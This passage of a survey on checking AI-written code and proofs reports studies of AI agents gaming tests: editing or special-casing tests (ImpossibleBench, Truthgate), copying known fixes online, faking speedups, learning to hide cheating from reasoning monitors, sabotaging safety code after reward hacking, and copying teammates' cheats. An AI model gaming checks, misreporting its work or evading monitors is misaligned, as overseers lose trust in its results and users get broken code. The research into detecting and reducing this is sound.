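METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found far fewer valid patches among rejected ones than OpenAI did (METR, 2026). It asked maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into a project) to review 31 rejected patches for 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. The two results are compatible because METR's patches came partly from older models, which fail for ordinary reasons such as writing incorrect code, whereas OpenAI selected tasks that a better model kept failing. As agents improve, flawed tests probably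 cause a growing share of their remaining failures.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken too. The engineers who reviewed the tasks found overly strict tests, missing requirements, and many tests that covered too little of the requested change.

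In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. When the tests required something the description left out, the engineers added it to the description without changing the tests. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then had to solve the task from the new description. One task asked an agent to list the applications on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions returned "Sample.app", and none had passed. After the engineers added to the description that ".app" should be removed, all five systems shown for this task solved it.

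Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. Every task now has at least one AI solution that passes, so the repairs dealt with the impossible tasks. The repairs did less to fix weak tests, because the engineers mostly discarded tasks that needed new tests. In Rajan's study, a model that deliberately wrote wrong patches got one past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from V2.

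### What maintainers would accept

A patch can fix the bug and still be unfit to use, for example because other developers would struggle to maintain it. In its main comparison, METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any proposed change. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of these, although all 47 had been merged into the project. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or did not properly fix the reported problem.

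METR warns against reading this finding as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have solved many of the style problems, and newer models may do better. The finding is that developers cannot judge from the tests alone how much work a patch that passes them still needs.

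METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller study that tried to estimate that work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its runs passed the developers' tests. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that a maintainer could accept unchanged. By a rough estimate, the four that had passed the tests each needed about 26 more minutes of human work, mostly on missing tests, documentation and formatting. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

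A program can check some of what maintainers want if somebody writes it down first. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) turned comments from real code reviews into explicit constraints with their own tests, and gave the constraints to the agents. Of 644 patches that passed the ordinary tests, 221 (34%) still broke the constraints.

### When agents look up the fix

All these benchmarks except DeepSWE use old problems from public projects, so the real fix is often easy to find online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, a coding-tool company, had an AI agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks. In 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the developers' change or the corrected file online and copied it almost word for word. In 9% of all attempts, it searched the project's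 history, which came with the task and still contained the later change that fixed the bug.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access. The table shows the scores on SWE-Bench Pro before and after.

| Model | Standard environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. Agents tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

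Opus 4.8 could probably have solved most of these tasks without help. It retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks (63% of the 87.1% it solved), but its score fell by only 14 points. Dan and colleagues similarly found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. They also report that on SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark that blocks known code-hosting sites, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

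A model in a sealed environment can still use what it remembers from training. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short hint about a task from Django, a web framework, and the model reproduced the developers' fix. On another Django task, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that isn't clearly specified in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that parameter and the Django version that might have introduced it.

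Tests cannot detect how an agent arrived at a fix because they run only the finished code. If one agent works out a fix and another copies the same fix from GitHub, their patches and test results are identical. To tell them apart, an auditor has to read the record of what each agent did.

Whether copying matters depends on what the result is for. A user who wants a bug fixed loses nothing if the agent finds a good fix online, and may even benefit, because the project's developers have already reviewed it. But a benchmark score is supposed to predict how the agent will do on new bugs, including bugs in private code, and nobody has published fixes for those. Jain accepts that open access is reasonable in tests of how well agents use the information around them, as long as whoever reports the score discloses that access.

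### When the tests measure speed

GSO is a benchmark in which agents try to make existing software run faster. A patch has to pass correctness tests and achieve at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. The speedup requirement adds a second measurement, which agents can satisfy without making the software better.

GSO used GPT-5 to compare each patch with the expert's version and vote several times on whether it was a real improvement. Its developers adjusted this detector after checking hundreds of its findings by hand. The detector classed about 30% of attempts as gaming the benchmark, and 18% of attempts both gamed it and passed the correctness tests. Most of these were too slow to succeed, but between 1% and 5% also met the speed requirement.

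One example comes from Datasets, a library for handling training data. It can fetch consecutive rows about 100 times faster than scattered ones, so it first checks whether the requested rows are consecutive. The expert's version compares every row number with the one expected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a version that checks only the first, middle and last. If a user asks for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, those three numbers are 0, 2 and 4, the same as for rows 0 to 4. The program then returns row 3 instead of row 7.

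The tests used consecutive, reversed and random lists, and a random list almost never fits the pattern. Claude may have intended this as an honest shortcut, but the faster code sometimes returns the wrong data. In another case, a Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a library that checks data, by deleting code that users need to save certain objects. The tests did not cover saving those objects.

### Who writes the tests, and when

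Tests are good at catching patches that leave the reported bug in place or break something the project already tests. Whether they catch other mistakes depends on who wrote them and when. Developers who write tests alongside a fix have one solution in mind, so their tests may require details of that solution and miss mistakes that would occur only in a different one.

Benchmark creators can reduce both problems by first trying their tests on known patches. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks for which engineers wrote both the request and the grading program. Each grader must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the unchanged code and a change that does nothing. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and adversarial patches that the grader must classify correctly. This tests for both faults in the "average" example. The best model,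 Claude Opus 5.5, scores 67.3%, although Pigott selected the tasks to be hard for current models.

Even careful test writers cannot foresee every mistake. When Yao and colleagues' system wrote tests using only the task description, the original tests and the reference solution, it caught 13% of the attempts that the full audit rejected. It caught 72% when it could also study up to three attempts per task and reuse the resulting tests on the other attempts.

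Agents often write their own tests to decide whether a patch is ready, but these tests can reject right patches as well as accept wrong ones. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, ran agents' tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol, the top-ranked model, rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the right ones. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 74% of the wrong patches and accepted 76% of the right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests detected the bug and classified every patch correctly on only 9% of tasks.

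Lu and colleagues counted a patch as right if it passed the official tests, so some of these errors may come from faults in those tests. In one task, the official tests check the order of a list of network addresses, but the bug report doesn't mention order. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests didn't check the order, so they accepted a patch that the official tests rejected.

Tests remain useful after the fix they were written for, because developers can run them again after every later change. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents sequences of three tasks on the same project. In two thirds of the cases where an agent started a later task from its own earlier changes, the code already failed some of the earlier hidden tests. Only 1.9% of the tasks that started from such code ended with every test passing. Rerunning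 old tests after each change can reveal this damage before an agent builds on it.

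## Programming tasks that can be passed only by cheating

An agent that submits a wrong patch may have made an honest mistake, so pass rates on ordinary tasks don't show how often agents put the tests above the user's request. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this directly by altering the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions.

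### How to make a task impossible

Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a number is prime, and one test requires the answer "true" for 7. Zhong and colleagues alter the tests in one of two ways. A *one-off* alteration changes the expected answer to "false", so only code that is wrong about 7 can pass. A *conflicting* alteration keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires "false". No ordinary function can satisfy both, so the agent has to interfere with the tests or write code that returns different answers for the same input.

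A language model wrote the alterations for 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest exercises, and for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Zhong and colleagues checked each altered SWE-bench task by running the developers' real fix and the unchanged code, and dropped the task if either passed. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit several times. The researchers instructed them to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

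The tests in these tasks reject every right answer, so c is zero in the acceptance formula. Every accepted answer is therefore wrong, and the pass rate equals the cheating rate.

Zhong and colleagues tested eight models from 2025. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. Cheating was much less common on the contest problems, and GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including special-casing, which means writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer.

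Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that contradictory tests can lead an agent to repair a test and openly say so, which many users would welcome. This is a fair objection to counting every edited test as cheating, although these agents were explicitly told not to edit tests. The objection is much weaker for special-casing, because a function that deliberately gives the wrong answer for 7 will also give that wrong answer to its users.

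### What reduces cheating

Two easy changes had large effects on OpenAI's models. The first replaced loose instructions with strict ones that tell the agent to stop if the tests are flawed instead of writing code around them. The second gave the agent a phrase it can use to end the task and call for a human.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | Conflicting contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
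| Strict instructions | Conflicting contest problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| A way to call for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to call for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions asked for a function that follows the description and passes all the tests. No function could do both, so an agent had to disobey part of the request. But both models cheated more than 85% of the time even when the instructions no longer asked them to pass the tests. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting tasks with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones. The option to call for a human also had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

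Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, their ordinary performance recovered, but they could still special-case the tests. Letting agents submit repeatedly and see which tests failed raised their honest pass rate from 80% to 83% on average, but also raised their cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

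### Models of 2026

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested three newer Claude models on the contest problems. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 60. Every cheat used special-casing, and none of the models passed a conflicting task. In 16 of the 55 cheats in Ghosh's main set, the agent wrote the special case before running any test.

Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions prevented most of this. The table shows the results on the same 60 one-off tasks.

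| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full record of the session | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Sonnet still solved nearly all of the 30 unaltered tasks in each condition. The plain prohibition worked best even though it doesn't mention an observer, so the risk of being caught probably isn't the whole explanation. Cheating also did not increase when Ghosh offered Sonnet a second tool and falsely described it as unrecorded.

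When Ghosh asked the models for a final report, they disclosed the special case in all 55 instances. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it. But UK AISI found that asking a model whether it had done anything prohibited did not reliably detect cheating. The models it tested had done more serious things, such as attacking systems outside the test, which may be harder to get a model to admit. Ghosh also worded the request neutrally, asking for anything the user should know.

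A low cheating rate on programming tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will behave on other work. Phan and colleagues gave nine agents tasks in ten categories, most with a planted clue that led to an answer the agent was not supposed to use. Unlike Zhong and colleagues, they made honest success look possible, so that agents would not treat the task as broken. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software category, but its cheating rate averaged 72% across all ten categories. The agents' averages ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, but Claude Opus 5.5 still opened a forbidden proof or otherwise cheated in 62% of the mathematics tasks.

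Cheating can also make it hard to tell what a model can do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested before. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and it considered neither figure reliable.

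### Hidden tests against a model that reads the code

Most real tasks are possible, so a pass doesn't prove that the agent cheated. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three ways to detect cheating on such tasks. They put each of 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where the agent could read and change everything, including the tests. To detect cheating, they held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, recorded any change to the test files, and had language models judge whether each solution was legitimate. A person reviewed everything that any method flagged.

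They first tried OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex clearly cheated once, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI once. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex special-cased four of these, Claude Code three and Gemini CLI two.

Hidden tests should expose an agent that fits its code to the tests it can see. Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were cheats, and three were crude shortcuts, such as returning a fixed answer for large inputs. The other four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's shortcuts also passed the hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues drew the hidden tests at random from the same collection as the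 visible ones, so the hidden tests can't cover a kind of input that the collection lacks.

Watching for edited files also raised false alarms. Gemini sometimes deleted the test files after finishing a correct solution, apparently to tidy up.

The model judge, GPT-5, did better. It read the problem and the final code. On the sound problems, it wrongly flagged one solution and missed no cheating that Gabor and colleagues know of. But the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases of cheating or shortcuts, and people did not read most of the solutions that nothing had flagged, so the judge may have missed some cases.

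Ghosh's results are similar. A model judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. Fixed rules, which checked for signs such as edited tests and test values copied into the code, caught only 27 of the cheats. Some code that special-cases the tests contains no copied values.

These results count against the claim that simple checkers suffice for code. A program can confirm that code gives the expected answers, but whether the code solves the general problem depends on how it gets them. In these studies, a model that read the code could usually tell whether it did. However, the model judges used by Zhong and colleagues caught 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where programs are much larger. One judge accepted an agent's excuse that the wrong behaviour was needed for compatibility with older code.

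Hidden tests are still useful because they take little compute and comments in the code can't affect their results. On the sound problems, the only outright cheat that passed them was by Gemini, which edited a test file but also wrote a correct solution. A developer could therefore run hidden tests first and have a model read only the solutions that pass.

### When the tests supply the reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, which can include cheating on the tests that determine the score. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Its cheating rate on altered contest problems rose from 3% to 38%. Versions of the model that were first trained to follow written principles, including never to game an evaluation, also learned to cheat under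 the same training.

Penalising cheating during training can teach a model to hide it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that had learned, while training on programming tasks, to pass the tests without doing the work. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of two common exploits when it read the model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer caught it. They recommended against putting such pressure on the reasoning, so that people can still learn from it.

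In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found similar results with monitors that were given no written reasoning. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, ten times in each setting. When they penalised cheating that a monitor detected, most runs still ended in cheating, because the model learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed.

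They also simulated monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. A simulated monitor that was right only 70% of the time worked at least as well as real monitors with higher accuracy, because the real monitors' mistakes followed patterns that the model could learn and random mistakes don't. Like an early estimate of f, a monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, a cheat earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Adding easier problems also reduced cheating, probably because honest attempts then succeeded more often.

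Developers can also close the loopholes beforehand. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from Xiaomi, describes agents that passed tests by finding leaked solutions in the task files or fetching the real fix online. The developers cleaned the tasks and then had agents search them for remaining exploits. The agents found many that the cleaning had missed and that the developers had not seen in training.

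### Whether cheating on tests leads to worse behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also misbehave elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model how to exploit tests, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. Then they trained it on coding tasks they knew to be exploitable, taken from Anthropic's own training.

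At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it began to do worse on tests of different behaviour. When asked to help with the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. The training had not rewarded either behaviour.

Safety training with ordinary chat questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting* were all effective. Inoculation prompting means telling the model in its training instructions that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model then cheated nearly all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, probably because a model with permission to cheat does not learn to see itself as breaking rules.

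*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar effect on the cheating itself. Two small models exploited a loophole almost every time when a sentence in the instructions pointed towards it, and almost never after the researchers removed that sentence. However, permission seems to work only if it is in the instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to give it in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as useful to developers, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Inoculation also leaves the original problem unsolved, because a model that cheats throughout training gets little practice at the actual task.

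Other researchers looking for the wider effect have had mixed results. *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, a reproduction with open models, found some of it. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two larger open models on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. The models learned to cheat and did so on new kinds of task too, but they did not become severely misaligned. Khursheed and colleagues, who used some of the same tasks, also found almost no severe misalignment. Anthropic had first taught its models about exploits and these two studies did not, which may explain the difference. The models also differed, so the cause is still unclear. There is much stronger evidence that models learn to cheat when exploitable tests reward it than there is for any wider effect.

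### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also pick up cheating without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems with one wrong test. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to report a task they could not complete. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it.

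Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even with an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this.

Rejecting cheats did not stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The agents that came next could still see the rejected code, and 34% of them cheated. In another experiment, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater.

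Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may take the label as permission, which fits the large difference it made. The record also shows them how to cheat, since a rejected cheat is still working code that passes the faulty test. Letting other agents see what a checker accepted or rejected can therefore raise f for later answers.

Warnings helped if they came early enough. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. This difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

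Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the tasks were unusual because honest code could never pass. Teams with sound tests would see honest work succeed and might copy that instead. Models also varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

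### Checks that pull against each other

Another way to make cheating harder is to combine checks so that a trick that passes one fails another. In a sorting task, the function that always returns an empty list passes a test that the output is in order, and a function that returns its input unchanged passes a test that no entry is missing or added. Only a correctly sorted list passes both tests.

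*Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026) recommends this approach for AI-written software. Regehr, a computer scientist who works on compilers and software testing, argues that a coding agent will do badly at whatever nobody checks. For example, a C compiler that Claude wrote passed a large established set of tests but still had 34 serious bugs that existing tools could easily have found by generating random programs. The compiler also produced slow code, and Regehr suspects that measuring speed in the agent's testing loop would have helped.

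The best example comes from another part of compiler work. A compiler can often make a program faster if it knows something about a value before the program runs. For instance, if a program doubles a whole number, the last binary digit of the result must be 0. A small function inside the compiler works out which digits are certain after each operation. It should be sound (it never marks a digit as certain when it could be different), precise (it finds as many certain digits as possible) and fast.

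A model could easily game any one of these goals on its own. A function that reports every digit as known looks perfectly precise but is often wrong, while one that reports no digits as known is sound and very fast but useless. When the checks apply together, the function has to find as many digits as it correctly can without taking too long, which is what people wanted. Regehr gave Codex one tool that verifies soundness and another that measures precision. Codex then wrote better functions than Regehr had seen in LLVM, a widely used compiler system, or in the results of an earlier automated search by Regehr's group. Some of the functions were very long because nothing limited their length, but a size cap would be easy to add.

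This case is unusually favourable because programs can check both main goals well. The soundness tool verifies the function instead of comparing it with a few expected answers, so the model has no list of tests to special-case. With ordinary tests, a model could fit its code to each check separately, and Regehr has seen models hard-code particular tests and leave out inconvenient measurements. People still need to watch the agent and inspect its work for this reason.

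Regehr also lists qualities of code that such checks largely cannot assess, including good architecture, modularity, ease of maintenance, the absence of duplicated or needlessly complicated code, and a polished user interface. One agent, asked for a small addition to LLVM, also wrote an elaborate system for coordinating parallel tasks, although LLVM was not running any tasks in parallel. Automatic tools catch some security faults but can miss others, such as the misuse of an encryption library. Regehr considered code written by the agents of early 2026 generally unsuitable for software in which these qualities matter.

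## Ordinary arguments translated into logic for a machine to check

Most arguments are written in ordinary prose, which a proof assistant cannot check. Examples include a student's written proof and a chatbot's explanation of why an employee qualifies for leave. To make such an argument checkable, developers have a model split it into steps and translate each step into a formal statement. A proof assistant or a solver (a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all hold at once) then tests the statements. This final check is exact and takes little compute, but anyone relying on it must also trust the model's translation.

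The argument "x² = 9, so x = 3, so x⁴ = 81", where x is a real number, reaches the right conclusion, but its first step is wrong because x could be −3. A faithful translation of that step is "for every real x, if x² = 9, then x = 3", and Lean can confirm that this is false.

The system can still miss the mistake. If it checks only whether x⁴ = 81 follows from x² = 9, the argument passes, even though the step in between is wrong. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a locality mismatch. It calls a difference between the formal statement and the written one a semantic mismatch, as happened in places with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A semantic mismatch would occur here if the translator made x a natural number, which would make the wrong step true.

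### Students' proofs in LeanSide

In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in an advanced undergraduate course on linear algebra. Students type a proof or upload a photo of one. Models split the proof into its smallest separate claims and write each claim as a Lean statement, which another model tries to prove. A model that has not seen the student's text then translates each Lean statement back into English so the student can compare it with the original step.

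Students submitted 137 proofs in the study sessions. Experts judged 56 of them correct, 57 erroneous and 24 incomplete. LeanSide accepted 41 of the 56 correct proofs (73%), marking 11 as erroneous and four as incomplete. It did better on single steps, rejecting only 40 (4%) of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully. But the proofs averaged about eight steps each, so even a low error rate per step affects many whole proofs.

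Some of these rejections happened because LeanSide uses fast models, supported by a library of lemmas that the researchers built around the expected solutions. A valid but unusual approach may need a lemma the library lacks. Students also leave out details that a human reader would fill in, such as the dimensions of a matrix, and the translator may then treat the matrix as an ordinary number.

The translation was unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the translator had corrected a student's small mistake. For instance, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean rejects such a product as meaningless before any attempt at a proof. The translator was instructed to preserve mistakes, but it also had to revise its statement until Lean accepted it, and the easiest revision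 was to restore the transpose.

Guo and colleagues report only one false acceptance, in which LeanSide misclassified a wrong claim as a repetition of a known fact and so didn't check it. But this count covers only faithfully translated steps. If the translator corrects a wrong step and Lean accepts the corrected version, the original step also gets a green mark, so the true number is probably higher.

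Students could often catch these repairs. They agreed with the experts about whether a translation was faithful on 87% of faithful steps and 83% of unfaithful ones. In 11 rounds of revision, students found their own mistake by noticing that the English restatement differed from what they had written. But they looked first at steps with error messages and sometimes ignored the green ones. LeanSide therefore makes them confirm every restatement before submitting the assignment.

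### Testing translators with broken steps

Checking translations by hand is slow, so *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) automates the check. It takes 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that experts found free of errors, and uses a model to make a small change to each that should make it invalid. The translator being tested then formalises both versions, and a prover tries to prove or refute each result. If the prover proves the formal version of a broken step, the translator has silently corrected it.

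In one example, the researchers broke a step that assumes 3ˣ = 5 by changing the number 45 in it to 51. The translator, Kimina, treated x as a real number in the original step but as a natural number in the broken one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the broken step became provable.

All four specialised translators often made silent corrections. Goedel was the best at formalising correct steps, but it also corrected more broken steps than the other three on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training translators to produce statements that can be proved. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made far fewer silent corrections.

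Failing this test is strong evidence that a translator is unfaithful. Passing it does little to show that the translator is faithful, because one that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid step into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

### Finding the first mistake in a proof

FaithSieve tries to find the first wrong step in a proof written by a model. To avoid locality mismatches, it splits the proof into small steps and records what the proof has established before and after each one. A model picks out suspicious steps and writes Lean statements for them. Before Lean's result can count, another model scores how faithful each statement is:

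score = √(premises × conclusion) × overall

Each part of the score is between 0 and 1. If a step relies on two assumptions and the Lean statement omits one of them, the premises part is 0.5. If the conclusion matches perfectly and the overall judgement is 0.9, the total score is about 0.64. Some faults, such as reversing an implication, disqualify a statement whatever its score. If the prover can neither prove nor refute a statement, FaithSieve treats the result as inconclusive, whereas LeanSide would have shown the student an error.

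Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style problems. The table shows how often each version, using GPT-5.4, correctly reported the first wrong step or that there was none.

| Method | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Full FaithSieve | 81.4% |
| Model reads the proof and judges it directly | 72.3% |
| FaithSieve with a looser faithfulness check | 70.9% |
| FaithSieve without the small steps | 60.9% |

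Without either safeguard, the system did worse than a model that didn't use Lean. The full system beat direct judging because it located errors more precisely and raised fewer false alarms. It wrongly flagged 14 of the 153 correct proofs, compared with 33 for direct judging, but each method accepted 8 of the 197 wrong ones.

The faithfulness check is weak. Human experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found 20 unfaithful. The check had accepted 13 of those 20, along with 105 of the 115 faithful statements. The share of faithful statements was therefore 85% before the check and only 89% among those it accepted. Six of the 13 unfaithful statements it accepted were trivial or vacuous, like the Kimina example.

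One of the paper's examples shows how narrow a formal check can be. A proof had reached the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. Lean confirmed that a is not 4/3. The paper's explanation then gives the correct value as 4/5, which the formal check did not cover. That value is also wrong, because adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a is 8/5.

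FaithSieve uses about 137 times as many tokens per problem as direct judging, and that much extra computation might improve any method. The researchers tested this with a small model on another set of problems. FaithSieve was exactly right 61% of the time, while a method that used a comparable amount of computation without Lean reached at most 55.5%.

### Prose and Lean written together

Another way to avoid mismatches is to write the prose and the formal proof at the same time. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models prove theorems by writing each sentence together with its Lean code. The models got no feedback from Lean, so they could not repair their mistakes. Lean then checked the code in order, and the first failure marked its sentence and every later one as incorrect.

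Each sentence has its own code, so a failure can be traced to one sentence. But the code can fail even when the mathematics is right, for example because it calls a lemma incorrectly, so a second model sorted the failures into mathematical and purely formal ones. It also discarded proofs whose prose and code did not match.

To audit the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 check a sample of proofs for mistakes without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed every proof whose first failure was purely formal. In the two largest categories of mathematical error, which they kept, Opus still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Opus can be wrong too, but success in Lean appears to be much better evidence that the prose proof is right than failure is that it is wrong.

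The researchers used the remaining 10,634 proofs to train small models that check prose without Lean. A model with 4 billion parameters labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, up from 48.2% before training. The same training on human-labelled solutions gave 60.3%. The gain in practical use was small. When the model chose among 16 attempts at an International Mathematical Olympiad-level problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Such a model takes little compute to run, but it doesn't give the exact final check that Lean does.

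### A leave policy as logic

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a version of this approach for company rules. A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and models turn it into variables and logical rules. When a chatbot answers a question, several models translate the question and answer into values for those variables. A solver then tests the answer against the rules.

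AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule for parental leave:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

Under this rule, a full-time employee whose tenureMonths is greater than 12 is eligible. Suppose an employee has worked full-time for 18 months and the chatbot answers, "You are eligible." The solver can test this answer by assuming that the employee is not eligible. The rule makes the employee eligible, which contradicts the assumption, so the answer must be right and the result is "valid".

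The translation is harder when the handbook grants leave after "a year's service". AWS recommends defining tenureMonths as the number of complete months worked. Someone who has worked for 12 months and 20 days then has a tenureMonths of 12, so the rule does not apply, because it requires more than 12. The table shows the result for the answer "You are eligible", including when the customer adds a reverse rule that nobody else is eligible.

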